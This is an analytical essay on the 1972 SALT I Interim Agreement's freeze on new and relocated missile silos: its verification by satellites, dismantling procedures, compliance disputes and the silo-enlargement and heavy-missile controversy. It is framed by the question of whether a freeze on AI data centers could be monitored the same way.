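# The SALT I freeze on new and relocated missile silos, and whether a freeze on AI data centers could be monitored the same way

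## What the United States and the Soviet Union froze in 1972

Under the five-year Interim Agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to start building new fixed launchers for intercontinental missiles. President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed it in Moscow on 26 May 1972, together with a treaty limiting defenses against ballistic missiles (the ABM Treaty). The two accords came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks and are known as SALT I. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's reference page *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks*, they were the first agreement between the two countries to limit their nuclear weapons systems. Neither government admitted the other's inspectors. Each monitored compliance with its own satellites, radars and other sensors, which the agreement calls national technical means.

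A similar freeze on new construction, also without inspectors, is one conceivable way to limit AI data centers, which house large numbers of specialized chips for training or running AI models. Whether it could work depends a good deal on what the United States and the Soviet Union chose to count in 1972, and why.

### The weapons

The 1972 text defines an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) as a land-based missile that can fly farther than the shortest distance between the northeastern edge of the continental United States and the northwestern edge of the continental Soviet Union. It gives no figure for that distance, but the follow-on treaty of 1979, SALT II, sets it at 5,500 kilometers in the text published by the Federation of American Scientists. A launcher is the installation that fires the missile. For most ICBMs of the period, this was a silo, a fixed, hardened underground shaft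 that holds one missile, though some older missiles stood on unprotected pads. A submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) is fired from a tube in a submarine, and each tube counts as a launcher.

One missile can carry several warheads. A missile whose warheads can each hit a separate target has multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles, or MIRVs, so a single silo can threaten several places. A bigger missile can lift a heavier payload (its "throw weight"), so it can carry more warheads or larger ones.

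The agreement distinguishes light from heavy ICBMs without defining either. Secretary of State William Rogers gave the US interpretation in the State Department (1972) letter submitting the accords to Nixon. He classed the US Minuteman and the Soviet SS-11 and SS-13 as light. The Soviet SS-9 was the only modern heavy missile in service. The US Titan and the Soviet SS-7 and SS-8 were in a separate group of older missiles, first deployed before 1964.

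### Unequal numbers

When the agreement was signed, the United States had 1,054 operational ICBM launchers and none under construction. The Soviet Union had about 1,618 by American estimate, including launchers under active construction, which it was allowed to finish. Both figures exclude launchers for testing and training. The agreement does not state a number of ICBM launchers for either side. It prohibited starting construction of more, which limited each side to the launchers it already had or was building.

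The Soviet lead was recent. A National Security Council staff memorandum, described in the Nixon Foundation's *A Glimpse of Nixon's Strategic Arms Concerns* (2016), put the Soviet force at 900 ICBM launchers in 1968 and projected between 1,100 and 1,500 by 1970. The United States had 1,054 in 1969 and no more than that in 1972.

The agreement did set numerical limits at sea, and these were also unequal. Each side could go above its starting level only by retiring an equal number of older launchers.

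| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers on 26 May 1972 | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
| SLBM launchers allowed without retiring older launchers | 656 | 740 |
| Ceiling on SLBM launchers | 710 | 950 |
| Ceiling on modern missile submarines | 44 | 62 |

The *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972) explain why Washington would sign the agreement. The staff of Henry Kissinger, then Nixon's national security adviser, wrote them around the time of the Moscow summit. They advised comparing the agreement with the situation the United States would face without one, not with an ideal agreement.

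The freeze constrained the United States very little. It had no intention of building more land-based missiles. Its next missile submarine was not due until the 1980s, or 1978 with the fastest possible program, so it could not have competed with the Soviet Union in missile numbers before then. The limit on launchers also left the Air Force free to fit MIRVs to its Minuteman missiles, which would raise the number of warheads on that force from about 1,100 to about 2,100 without building new silos. The agreement did not cover bombers, and the United States had about 450 B-52s against some 190 Soviet heavy bombers.

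The Soviet Union, meanwhile, was still building missile submarines. Kissinger's staff estimated that Soviet shipyards turned out eight or nine a year and could bring the fleet to between 80 and 85 modern boats, with more than 1,000 missiles, within five years. The ceiling was 62 boats. White House talking points from May 1972, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, put the difference at about 25 submarines.

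These documents were written to win support for the agreement and should be read with that in mind. The argument for the submarine freeze rests on a visible rate of production. The argument for the ICBM freeze is weaker, and Kissinger's office partly conceded this in its notes, writing that the Soviet Union had perhaps not meant to go above its present number of silos. If so, the ICBM freeze gave the United States some assurance about the next five years but did not reduce the force it would have faced.

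### The critics and the Jackson amendment

Kissinger's staff listed the criticisms they expected. One was that the agreement "ratifies not parity but Soviet superiority", because the Soviet Union could catch up in MIRVs while the United States could not catch up in numbers of missiles.

Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat with a long record on defense and a deep distrust of détente, made nearly the same argument. "You cannot freeze technology," he said in a press article reprinted in the Congressional Record (1972), and in a permanent treaty "technology cannot substitute for numbers." In his view, the American lead in warheads was temporary, but a ceiling on launchers would leave the United States with fewer of them than the Soviet Union for as long as the ceiling lasted.

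Jackson offered an amendment to the resolution approving the agreement, without trying to defeat the agreement itself. The amendment asked the President to seek a future treaty that would not hold American intercontinental forces to levels "inferior to the limits provided for the Soviet Union". It expressed the sense of Congress and did not change the 1972 limits. The Senate adopted it on 14 September 1972 by 56 votes to 35, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 824*. The administration had accepted Jackson's rationale only after the Foreign Relations Committee sent the accords to the floor without reservations.

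Jackson's definition of equality is harder to establish. Michael Krepon, an arms control analyst who collected his floor statements in Arms Control Wonk's *The Jackson Amendment* (2009), found several versions within five weeks. On 3 August Jackson asked for the same number of land-based and sea-based missiles. On 11 August he wanted equal numbers of launchers with throw weight taken into account, and by 7 September he was including intercontinental bombers. Krepon thinks the vagueness helped Jackson set himself up as judge of the next treaty. He may be right, but equality was also hard to define. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* cites the two countries' different mixes of weapons and different obligations to allies as reasons the negotiators struggled to define strategic equivalence.

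The critics were largely right in their central prediction. The Office of the Secretary of Defense (OSD) Historical Office records that new Soviet missiles combining large throw weight, better accuracy and MIRVs became a real threat to Minuteman in the years after SALT I. A couple of hundred of them could have destroyed America's most accurate land-based missiles in a surprise attack. The American lead in MIRVs did prove temporary. But this does not show that the United States would have been better off without the agreement. The White House had argued in May 1972 that, without an agreement, there would have been no limit on the number of SS-9s, and so none on the number of warheads the Soviet Union could eventually put on them. Later Soviet progress on MIRVs does not undermine that argument, and arguably strengthens it.

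### Why launchers and not missiles

The agreement limited missile silos, although the main danger came from the missiles and their warheads. This choice goes back to 1964, when the United States proposed a freeze on strategic nuclear delivery vehicles, meaning the missiles and bombers themselves, and the Soviet Union rejected it.

Sidney Graybeal, who worked on foreign missile programs at the CIA before taking part in the SALT I negotiations, discussed the proposal in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). He wrote that the Soviet Union rejected it "purportedly for verification reasons", because the freeze would have required extensive inspections on Soviet soil. In his view, secrecy was a national asset for the Soviet Union, which expected something in return for giving any of it up. He thought a second reason was probably just as important. The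 Soviet Union was behind in 1964, so a freeze would have fixed its inferiority in place, and each side preferred to negotiate from strength. Graybeal was speaking for himself and partly from memory, so this is an informed participant's judgment, not a finding from Soviet records. It is consistent with the change in missile forces, since by 1972 the Soviet Union had the larger ICBM force and a freeze had become much easier for it to accept.

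Around 1966, American officials working on arms control responded to the inspection problem by shifting their attention from delivery vehicles to launchers. According to Graybeal, they did so because national technical means could monitor launchers more readily than missiles. A satellite cannot count missiles inside a factory or storage building, but a silo requires a large excavation, takes time to build and stays in the same place. Graybeal also credited improvements in American intelligence with making SALT I possible.

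A ceiling on launchers does not limit how many missiles a country manufactures or keeps in reserve, or how many warheads each missile carries. The negotiators did try to limit warheads. According to Kissinger's office, the American side wanted to limit the testing and deployment of MIRVs, which it considered the easiest activities to verify. The Soviet side wanted to limit production and deployment, but would not accept the inspections that Washington thought a production limit needed. They reached no agreement on MIRVs, so both countries remained free to add warheads without adding silos.

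### The terms and how long they lasted

The agreement has eight articles and a protocol, and its full text is in the Federation of American Scientists' *Interim Agreement* (1972). Article I bans starting construction of additional fixed ICBM launchers, which in effect also bars either side from moving the ones it has. Article II forbids converting launchers for light or older ICBMs into launchers for modern heavy ones. Article III and the protocol set the submarine limits. Article IV permits modernization and replacement within the other rules. Article V requires each side to verify compliance by national technical means, and forbids it to interfere with the other side's means or impede them by deliberate concealment. Article VI assigns the Standing Consultative Commission, a private US-Soviet body, to help carry out the agreement. The last two articles commit the parties to further negotiations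 and set the agreement's duration. The freeze did not cover mobile ICBMs. The Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* reports that the Soviet Union objected to including them on the ground that neither side had any.

Much of the detail is in three kinds of statement attached to the articles. The heads of the two delegations initialed *agreed statements* on the day of signature. In *common understandings*, one delegation made a statement and the other replied that it corresponded to its own view. *Unilateral statements* record the position of one side only. Graybeal told the senators that the articles, agreed statements and common understandings bound both parties, and that unilateral statements bound nobody and could not be relied on to influence the Soviet Union. Both governments still made them. In one, the Soviet delegation claimed a right to more submarines if America's NATO allies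 built more of theirs, and the American delegation rejected the claim. A more consequential American statement concerned the definition of a heavy missile.

Nixon submitted the Interim Agreement to both houses of Congress for approval by joint resolution, rather than to the Senate as a treaty. The House accepted the Senate's amended version by 308 votes to 4, as Voteview's *92nd Congress > House > Vote 594* records. Nixon signed the resolution on 30 September 1972, and the agreement entered into force on 3 October, along with the ABM Treaty. The delay mattered little, because the delegations had already agreed that, in the meantime, neither side would do anything the accords would prohibit.

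The Interim Agreement was to last five years unless a fuller agreement replaced it sooner, and either party could withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests. No replacement was in force when the five years ended in October 1977, but the two governments continued to observe it. Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner on the Standing Consultative Commission, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that when the commission met in August 1979, the two sides exchanged the notifications required by its procedures under the Interim Agreement, as they customarily did at the start of a session.

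By then the commitment was political and no longer legal, and President Ronald Reagan ended the American side of it in 1986. According to the Aerospace Corporation (2021), he said the Soviet Union had not kept its political commitment to observe the SALT agreements. The United States would therefore base its forces on the Soviet threat and "not on standards contained in the SALT structure". He did not expect the number of American strategic weapons to grow appreciably as a result. The United States had observed the agreement for about fourteen years, nearly nine of them after it legally expired.

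## The ban on starting new silos, and how it also stopped moving old ones

The rest of the freeze depends on Article I, which is one sentence long. According to the text reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, neither government may "start construction of additional fixed land-based" ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972. Most of those words narrow the ban, and some of the omissions later caused trouble.

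### The wording of Article I

The ban applies to starting construction of a launcher, so each side could finish those it had already begun. Agreed Statement B confirms this for launchers "under active construction" on the day of signature. The agreement does not define when construction starts or what makes it active. In practice, the first sign a satellite could photograph would be an excavation. The word "active" counts against a claim to resume work on a shaft abandoned before 1972.

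The ban on "additional" launchers set a baseline without giving a number. A launcher was additional if it neither existed nor was under active construction on 26 May 1972. Each government therefore had to rely on its own count of the other's launchers, and Washington's estimate was about 1,618. SALT II, by contrast, came with an agreed data base of strategic weapons by category, and Robert Buchheim told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC) would maintain it.

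The words "fixed" and "land-based" exclude launchers on vehicles and in submarines. Agreed Statement A limits the ban to missiles of intercontinental range, so each side could keep building launchers for shorter-range missiles. Article I does not expressly prohibit converting one of those into an ICBM launcher, although a government that did so would have had trouble denying that it had gained an additional ICBM launcher. SALT II added a separate ban on such conversions. Underground construction at a missile base was also legal if it was not for a launcher. For example, the silos of a new design that American intelligence noticed in 1973 turned out to be for launch control.

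The cutoff date in Article I is harder to explain. Nixon and Brezhnev signed the agreement on 26 May, but Article I prohibits only starts after 1 July, and the agreement did not enter into force until 3 October. Taken alone, Article I would have let either side start new silos in the five weeks after the signing, and it would not have legally bound either side until October.

Two other texts narrow that opening. Agreed Statement B permits completion only of launchers that were under active construction at signature, so it did not allow a silo begun in June to be completed. The standstill understanding covered the months before entry into force. On 6 May Vladimir Semenov, the head of the Soviet delegation, offered to observe both accords from the date of signature. The American delegation accepted on 20 May, on the understanding that this ruled out any action the accords would prohibit once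 in force.

Once in force, Article I prohibited only starts after 1 July, so a lawyer could still have defended beginning a silo in June, though finishing it would have been much harder to defend. This seems not to have mattered in practice. Sidney Graybeal, the American commissioner on the SCC from 1973 to 1976, gave the Senate Foreign Relations Committee a list of the compliance questions that each government had raised, and it does not include silos begun in the five weeks before 1 July.

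### Why neither side could move a silo

The agreement contains no clause on relocation, but Article I effectively bans it. A silo is a hardened shaft in the ground, so a government can "move" one only by digging a new shaft elsewhere and closing the old one. Digging the new shaft means starting construction of a fixed launcher, which Article I prohibits, and closing the old one afterwards does not undo the violation.

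One could object that "additional" refers to the total number of launchers, so a new silo that replaces a closed one would not count as additional. Article IV also permits "modernization and replacement" of launchers, so a government that wanted to move its missiles farther from a border or to better ground could have described the new silos as replacements.

The objection is reasonable, but other parts of the agreement count against it. Article IV applies only "subject to the provisions" of the agreement, so it cannot authorize what Article I forbids. When the negotiators wanted a new launcher in one place to replace an old one in another, they wrote out the terms, with a list of eligible launchers, numerical ceilings and a requirement to dismantle. They did this only for submarines. The commentary that the Aerospace Corporation publishes with the text also concludes that the ban on new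 starts "in effect, also bars relocation of existing launchers".

This reading also made the agreement easier to monitor. If the parties had been free to move silos, a photograph of a new excavation would not have been enough to show a violation. An analyst would also have had to work out which old silo the new one replaced and confirm that its owner had closed it. With relocation banned, a new ICBM silo anywhere outside a test range was a violation, whatever was happening at other sites. If a freeze on data centers allowed operators to move them, monitors would again have to match each new site to an old one and confirm that the old one had closed.

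SALT II, formally the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), made the ban on moving launchers explicit. The first paragraph of Article IV repeats the ban on additional fixed launchers, and the second commits each party "not to relocate fixed ICBM launchers".

The new paragraph more likely reflects the structure of SALT II, which made a ban on relocation less obvious, than a gap in the 1972 text that had allowed it. SALT II set a combined ceiling on ICBM launchers, SLBM launchers, heavy bombers and air-launched ballistic missiles, at 2,400 and later 2,250, and let each side choose its own mix within the limit. Closing one silo and digging another would have left the total unchanged, so the case for allowing relocation would have been stronger than in 1972. SALT II never entered into force, so the explicit ban never legally bound either government.

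### Test ranges and mobile launchers

The freeze allowed some construction of fixed ICBM launchers. Agreed Statement D let both sides build or convert launchers at test ranges, but only for testing and training. It also prohibited any "significant increase" in the number of test and training launchers, and applied the same limit separately to those for modern heavy ICBMs.

Agreed Statement D does not put a figure on "significant", although the two delegations did agree on a percentage for the enlargement of existing silos. The rule about a launcher's purpose was also hard to check, because a silo that can launch a missile in a test can presumably launch one in a war. A satellite could show where a launcher stood and how many others were near it, but not what its owner intended to do with it. The limit on numbers was therefore probably more useful than the rule about purpose.

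The gap for mobile launchers was larger. The American delegation had proposed that Article I or an agreed statement explicitly ban their deployment. On 20 May 1972, six days before the signing, it withdrew the proposal "in the interest of concluding the Interim Agreement" and agreed to leave the question to later negotiations. It also stated unilaterally that the United States would consider deployment of operational land-mobile launchers during the period of the agreement "inconsistent with the objectives of that Agreement".

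According to the Aerospace Corporation commentary, Washington wanted to ban mobile launchers because they were difficult to verify. Moscow opposed banning them even in a future comprehensive agreement.

Because the American statement was unilateral, it did not bind the Soviet Union, which could have deployed mobile ICBMs without breaking the agreement. The statement also covered only operational launchers, so even on the American view either side could develop and test mobile ones. The freeze therefore applied to the launchers that satellites could count most easily but not to mobile launchers, which would be the hardest to count. It may also have made mobile missiles more attractive, since a government that wanted more land-based ICBMs could no longer dig new silos for them.

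SALT II would have closed part of the gap by making mobile ICBM launchers subject to its relevant limits once its protocol expired, unless the parties agreed not to deploy them at all. But the ban on new construction still applied only to "fixed" launchers, so building a new mobile launcher would have used up part of a side's total allowance but would not in itself have been a violation.

### Old ICBM launchers for new submarine launchers

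The agreement allowed one exchange between land-based and sea-based launchers. A side could add SLBM launchers above its starting number by retiring an equal number of ICBM launchers of types deployed before 1964 or launchers on older submarines.

The formula appears in instructions that Moscow sent its delegation shortly before the summit. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, gave a copy to Henry Kissinger, and Kissinger (1972) wired it to Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, in Helsinki on 17 May. The Soviet Union then had 48 modern submarines operational or under construction. Launchers on any further submarines would enter service "in lieu of older-type ICBM launchers built before 1964" and launchers on older submarines.

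The protocol allowed the Soviet Union to go from 740 SLBM launchers to 950 if it retired one launcher for each of the 210 it added. The United States could go from 656 to 710, an increase of 54, which matched its number of older ICBM launchers. The following table shows both forces with and without a full exchange, assuming every retired launcher was an ICBM launcher. The Soviet ICBM figures are based on the American estimate.

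| | ICBM launchers | SLBM launchers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, no exchange | 1,054 | 656 | 1,710 |
| United States, full exchange | 1,000 | 710 | 1,710 |
| Soviet Union, no exchange | about 1,618 | 740 | about 2,358 |
| Soviet Union, full exchange | about 1,408 | 950 | about 2,358 |

Neither side could reverse the exchange by giving up submarine launchers to get more silos, and retiring a modern silo earned no credit. The protocol also counted modern SLBMs on any submarine toward the total, so a side could not keep new missiles out of the count by putting them in old submarines.

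A full exchange would have replaced some of the oldest weapons in each force with some of the newest, without reducing the number of launchers. The option had little value for the United States during the five-year agreement, because its next missile submarine was still years away. The Soviet Union was building submarines quickly and had passed 740 launchers by August 1975, about three years into the agreement, according to testimony before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. In practice, therefore, the dismantling rules applied only to the Soviet Union.

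### Taking a launcher out of service

If the owner of a retired launcher can quickly reopen it, this kind of exchange in effect raises the total. Agreed Statement E therefore required dismantling to begin when the replacement submarine started its sea trials, and to finish "in the shortest possible agreed period of time". Graybeal told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that sea trials began when a submarine left its port, not when it moved around inside it.

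The SCC worked out the details, and Kissinger and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, signed the resulting procedures on 3 July 1974. The procedures set a limit of four months from the start of sea trials. They were strict, and Graybeal said the United States had obtained about 80 percent of what it first asked for. It could ask for a lot because, as he pointed out, only the Soviet Union was dismantling launchers.

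Both governments kept the procedures secret at Soviet request. *Report of DCI SAL Steering Group on Soviet Dismantling and Destruction* (Knoche, 1976), a CIA document that has since been declassified, quotes long passages of them next to the agency's findings. E. Henry Knoche chaired the intelligence group that monitored strategic arms limits, and his report went to the Director of Central Intelligence, George Bush.

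The procedures required the owner of any launcher to remove the missiles, warheads and mobile equipment from the site, and to dismantle the fixed equipment for launching, for erecting and handling missiles, and for handling propellant. Further steps depended on the type of site:

- At an unprotected site, the owner had to make the launch pad unusable over an area at least 20 meters across, do the same to the control bunker, and take away the fuel tanks. Earth could cover the remains after six months.
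- At a silo, the owner had to dismantle or destroy the door and its rails, the exhaust ducts, the launch tube and the structure at the top of the shaft, and remove the pieces. The shaft then had to stay open for six months before anyone could fill it in.

Satellites had repeated chances to photograph the result during the six months. This mattered because Article V provided only for observation from outside, though it did not rule out more intrusive methods.

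Official accounts differ on the general principle behind these steps. In its July 1979 compliance report, which the Senate Foreign Relations Committee printed with its hearing, the State Department wrote that reactivating a dismantled launcher "should take substantially more time than construction of a new one". The procedures themselves set a weaker standard. In the passage that Knoche quoted, reactivation time "would not be substantially less than the time required for new construction", so reopening an old launcher could take about as long as building a new one, or even slightly less. The original text is better evidence than a later summary for the public.

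The weaker standard was arguably sufficient. If reopening an old launcher takes about as long as building a new one, a government would gain little time by cheating at the old site. The procedures also required that national technical means be able to detect reactivation, so the other side would have had about as much warning either way.

### The late launchers of 1976

The Soviet Union missed the four-month limit in early 1976. According to the State Department's 1979 report, the Soviets had to dismantle 51 launchers and did not finish 41 of them on time. Knoche's count was slightly worse, with only eight of the 51 completely dismantled by about 1 March.

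American officials saw that the Soviet Union would be late in dismantling old launchers and decided to raise the matter in the SCC, but the Soviet side acknowledged the delay first. It promised to finish by 1 June and agreed to an American demand that no more submarines with replacement launchers begin sea trials until then. Each new submarine would have increased the number of launchers awaiting dismantling.

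The State Department reported that the Soviet Union met both conditions, but the CIA's records make this less certain. On 1 June the Soviet side gave notice that it had dismantled all 51 launchers according to the procedures. Another submarine with 16 launchers began sea trials early that month. By late October the number due had risen to 67, but the CIA could confirm full dismantling of only 39.

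| October 1976 | Required | Observed by the CIA |
|---|---|---|
| Dismantling complete | 67 | at least 39, and 20 more essentially complete |
| Dismantling under way | 56 | 49 |
| Total | 123 | 108 |

At the sites with the 20 "essentially" complete launchers, the remaining work was mostly clearing away equipment and dismantled parts. If those launchers count, the total is 59, close to the 61 the Soviet side had claimed on 28 September. If they do not, the notice of 1 June was probably inaccurate. The State Department seems to have applied the looser test. It acknowledged "minor procedural discrepancies" at some sites but concluded that nobody could fire missiles from the launchers or quickly reactivate them.

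In September 1979 the columnist Jack Anderson claimed in the *Washington Post* that the Soviet Union had exceeded its limit of 740 submarine launchers as early as August 1975, and that officials had tolerated this. Frank Church, the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, asked his witnesses about the claim. Raymond McCrory, who headed the CIA's SALT support staff, replied that exceeding 740 was legal as long as dismantling had begun, and that by then the Soviet Union had started dismantling 34 older launchers.

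McCrory also confirmed the report in Anderson's column that American intelligence had expected the Soviet side to report six launchers above 740, and that it reported 23. Analysts checked and found that the Soviet figure was right. The disagreement was apparently about whether one more submarine had gone out on sea trials. The required notification gave Washington better information than its own estimate had, but only because Washington could check the number afterwards.

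The witnesses distinguished between violating the agreement and violating the procedures. McCrory had no evidence that the Soviet Union had ever had more operational launchers than the agreement allowed. Graybeal called the delay a clear violation of the procedures, and the only violation he knew of. Senator Edmund Muskie objected that the procedures existed to protect the agreement, so failing to follow them looked like at least a technical breach of the agreement too.

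Muskie probably had the better legal argument. Agreed Statement E requires dismantling to follow the agreed procedures, and Graybeal himself had told the senators that agreed statements were binding. McCrory's answer is more persuasive on the military question, because a launcher stripped of its equipment three months late does not threaten anyone. The Soviet Union kept to the four-month limit afterwards, according to Graybeal. He also thought the United States was spending too much on checking the last details of nearly dismantled sites, and that its intelligence services had more pressing work.

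### The 177 old American launchers

In early 1975 the Soviet Union raised its own question, about the condition of 177 retired launchers across the continental United States that had once held Atlas and Titan I missiles. The Air Force had deactivated all of them by the end of 1966, so they were not among the 1,054 launchers that the United States had in 1972. But nobody had dismantled them to the standard of the 1974 procedures.

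The United States answered that the launchers were obsolete, that they had been deactivated before the agreement, and that neither the agreement nor the procedures applied to them. It nevertheless gave the SCC some information on their condition to show that they could not be reactivated easily or quickly. According to Graybeal, the government collected details on all 177, including which ones it had sold, and photographed some. The commission's discussion ended in mid-1975.

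Graybeal did not believe the launchers really worried the Soviets. He thought they raised the issue mainly to balance American questions about Soviet dismantling. He told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that Soviet officials could look up a sale in county records, or drive to a site and walk up to the silo. Buchheim agreed that they could, but said they would never accept this as a substitute for national technical means. Formally, the agreement had to be verifiable from outside the country, even if anyone could visit the site.

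He also said that some of the 177 launchers were "substantially intact" and that the United States had not destroyed them as rigorously as the later procedures required. "We find absolutely nothing wrong with that because we are the good guys," he said, acknowledging the double standard.

Graybeal may well have been right about the motive, but the text was unclear. Article I prohibits starting "additional" launchers without listing the existing ones, so refitting a silo abandoned six years before the agreement could count as either starting an additional launcher or modernizing an old one. American officials would probably not have ignored 177 partly intact silos in the Soviet Union. The negotiators eventually settled the matter in a SALT II common understanding, which excludes the 177 former Atlas and Titan I launchers from the treaty's limits and describes them as no longer operational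 and partially dismantled. For other weapons, SALT II adopted a stricter rule, under which a launcher in reserve or storage continued to count until its owner dismantled it, destroyed it, or otherwise removed it from the total under agreed procedures.

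## Silo enlargement and the dispute over heavy missiles

Article I froze the number and location of silos, but Article IV still let each government put newer missiles into old silos. Under this provision, the Soviet Union installed larger missiles with several warheads each. The U.S. government thought one of them, the SS-19, was too large for the silos it went into. Sidney Graybeal ranked this dispute third in importance to American security among the eight compliance questions the United States raised.

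### How the three rules fit together

In 1972 American officials worried most about the heavy SS-9. Graybeal recalled that they were arguing about whether it already carried MIRVs. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Alarming Soviet Developments* (1980), Soviet engineers had first flown a version with three warheads in 1966, within a month of the first American MIRV test. That version lacked the maneuvering stage, or "bus", that aims and releases each warhead on later MIRV missiles, but some American analysts still came to regard it as a rudimentary MIRV.

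Article I stopped the Soviet Union from digging more silos for the SS-9, but not from converting silos built for smaller missiles. Article II prohibited the conversion of launchers for light or pre-1964 ICBMs into launchers for modern heavy ones. Together, the two articles prevented either side from increasing its number of modern heavy launchers.

Because the agreement does not define "light" and "heavy" missiles, Agreed Statement C provided a physical check. According to the text from the Federation of American Scientists, the dimensions of ICBM silos "will not be significantly increased" during modernization and replacement. This limit prevents a country from installing a much wider missile in a silo, regardless of whether the missile is called light or heavy. Satellites can also photograph a silo's width, at least while the shaft is open.

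The three rules did not prevent two kinds of growth. A side could replace a heavy missile with a newer heavy missile, as the Soviet Union did when it put the SS-18 into SS-9 silos. The rules also did not clearly cover a missile larger than the SS-11 but smaller than the SS-9, if it fitted into an SS-11 silo.

### What "10-15 percent" allowed

The two delegations agreed on a numerical limit for "significantly increased". On the day of signature, Gerard Smith stated that an increase would not exceed "10-15 percent of the present dimensions" of the silos, and Vladimir Semenov replied that this matched the Soviet understanding. The limit was therefore a common understanding and bound both sides.

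The definition was still poor because it set the limit as a range instead of a single number. It plainly allowed an increase of 9 percent and prohibited one of 16 percent, but a government that had enlarged a silo by 13 percent could expect an argument. The natural reading is that the limit was 15 percent, though the wording leaves some room for the stricter view.

The word "dimensions" causes more trouble, because the increase in a silo's volume depends heavily on which dimension the owner changes and whether he may change both. A silo is roughly a cylinder, so its volume is proportional to its depth and to the square of its diameter. If the diameter grows by a fraction *a* and the depth by a fraction *b*, the volume is multiplied by (1 + *a*)² × (1 + *b*).

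| Change to the silo | Added volume at 10 percent | Added volume at 15 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Depth only | 10 percent | 15 percent |
| Diameter only | 21 percent | 32 percent |
| Depth and diameter | 33 percent | 52 percent |

The same sentence could thus permit an increase in volume of anywhere from 10 to 52 percent. The 52 percent reading was at least defensible, because the sentence refers to "dimensions" in the plural and does not count an increase in one against the allowance for the other.

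American negotiators later tried to rule out 15 percent increases in both the length and the diameter of a silo. *Joint Draft Text Modifications Required to Codify Agreed Provisions*, a formerly top-secret American paper, contains a joint draft of SALT II from 13 November 1975, with each side's wording in brackets. The United States proposed a limit of 15 percent on an increase in either dimension. If a government increased both, the two percentages together could not exceed 15. The Soviet side kept the old formula of 10-15 percent of "the dimensions". More than three years after SALT I was signed, the two governments still had not agreed on how to write the limit.

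The two sides settled the dispute by limiting volume. Article IV of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* prohibits increasing a silo's original internal volume by more than 32 percent, and lets each side decide how to divide the increase between diameter and depth. The treaty does not explain the figure, but it almost certainly comes from the earlier 15 percent limit. Making a silo 15 percent wider without changing its depth multiplies its volume by 1.15 × 1.15, or about 1.32. This was also the largest increase in volume possible under the American proposal of 1975, which required using the whole allowance on diameter. Increasing both diameter and depth by 10 percent would add 33 percent, so the figure could have come from a different compromise, but 15 percent is the closer match.

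The new rule was stricter than the loosest reading of the 1972 limit because it ruled out a 52 percent increase in volume. It still limited any increase in diameter to just under 15 percent, but it was looser than the strictest reading because a government that left the diameter unchanged could now make a silo 32 percent deeper.

SALT II also set the baseline for measuring enlargement, in an agreed statement that defines "original" as the silo's internal dimensions on 26 May 1972, or on the day it became operational if that was later. The American delegation had already used this definition in the 1975 draft. The definition prevents a government from enlarging a silo and then using the new size as the baseline for enlarging it again. Two successive 15 percent increases in diameter would add 75 percent to the volume.

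### The failed attempt to define "heavy"

The American delegation first tried to limit the missiles themselves, by agreeing on a volume above which an ICBM would count as heavy, and a limit on silos was its second choice. Graybeal told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the proposed line was 70 cubic meters, roughly the volume of the SS-11. *SALT I Revisited*, a critical paper that the conservative Heritage Foundation published in 1979, shortly before the signing of SALT II, gives the figure as 79. Graybeal took part in the talks but was speaking partly from memory. The SS-19's volume was well above both figures, so it would have counted as heavy under either.

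The Soviet delegation refused. Smith told senators in 1972 that the Soviets saw no need for a definition, because both sides knew what "heavy" and "light" meant and could tell the two apart. This was true of the missiles then in service, but it did not settle how to classify a missile of intermediate size, the only kind likely to cause a dispute.

Graybeal thought, more simply, that the Soviet negotiators knew how large the SS-19 would be and would not agree to a limit that would prohibit it. He was inferring their motive, but the timing supports him. The Soviet Union began flight-testing the SS-19 in April 1973, so its designers must have settled the approximate size well before May 1972.

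The American side had some warning of the new Soviet missiles. Senator Charles Percy, a Republican from Illinois, said at the 1979 hearing that the Soviets had spoken during SALT I of a coming missile about midway in size between the SS-11 and the larger SS-9. Graybeal corrected him, saying that the remark came up in a conversation between two advisers and was not an official Soviet statement. But he agreed that the American delegation had expected new missiles and thought they would probably be larger.

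The American delegation failed to get an agreed definition of a heavy missile, so it issued its own on the last day of the talks. It said the United States would treat an ICBM as heavy if its volume was "significantly greater" than that of the largest light ICBM then in service in either country, and it added "the premise" that the Soviet side would give this due account. The statement was weak even as American policy, because it did not put a number on "significantly" and because it expressed a hope that the Soviet delegation had given no reason to hold. According to the State Department's 1979 compliance report, the Soviets made clear that they did not agree with the statement.

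### The SS-19 reaches its silos

The United States first complained about the SS-19 nearly two years after flight tests began. When Percy asked about the delay, Raymond McCrory of the CIA replied that his analysts could not determine the missile's volume with any precision until some time after the first tests. Graybeal added that officials in Washington had also disagreed about how to approach the problem. By the time of the complaint, the Soviet Union was installing the missile. The Heritage Foundation dates the start of deployment to 1974 and puts the SS-19's volume at more than 60 percent above that of the SS-11 it replaced. If the SS-11's volume was roughly 70 cubic meters, the SS-19's was at least 112.

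The United States raised the matter in the Standing Consultative Commission in early 1975. According to Graybeal, it described the SS-19 as inconsistent with the American unilateral statement. It did not accuse the Soviet Union of breaking Article II or Agreed Statement C. The State Department later wrote that the purpose was to emphasize the importance the United States attached to the distinction between light and heavy missiles, in both the existing agreement and the one under negotiation.

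The commission soon stopped discussing the issue because the SALT II delegations were already negotiating a dividing line. Graybeal thought this was sensible, because a government is likely to "buy the same horse twice" if it negotiates one issue in two places.

The American definition in the joint draft of November 1975, however, classed an ICBM as heavy if its volume or throw-weight exceeded that of the largest non-heavy ICBM deployed before the signing of the new agreement. The unilateral statement of 1972 had used the missiles in service in 1972. Less than a year after complaining about the SS-19, the United States had thus proposed a definition under which that missile could become the standard for a light ICBM, as it eventually did.

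### How a larger missile fits into the same silo

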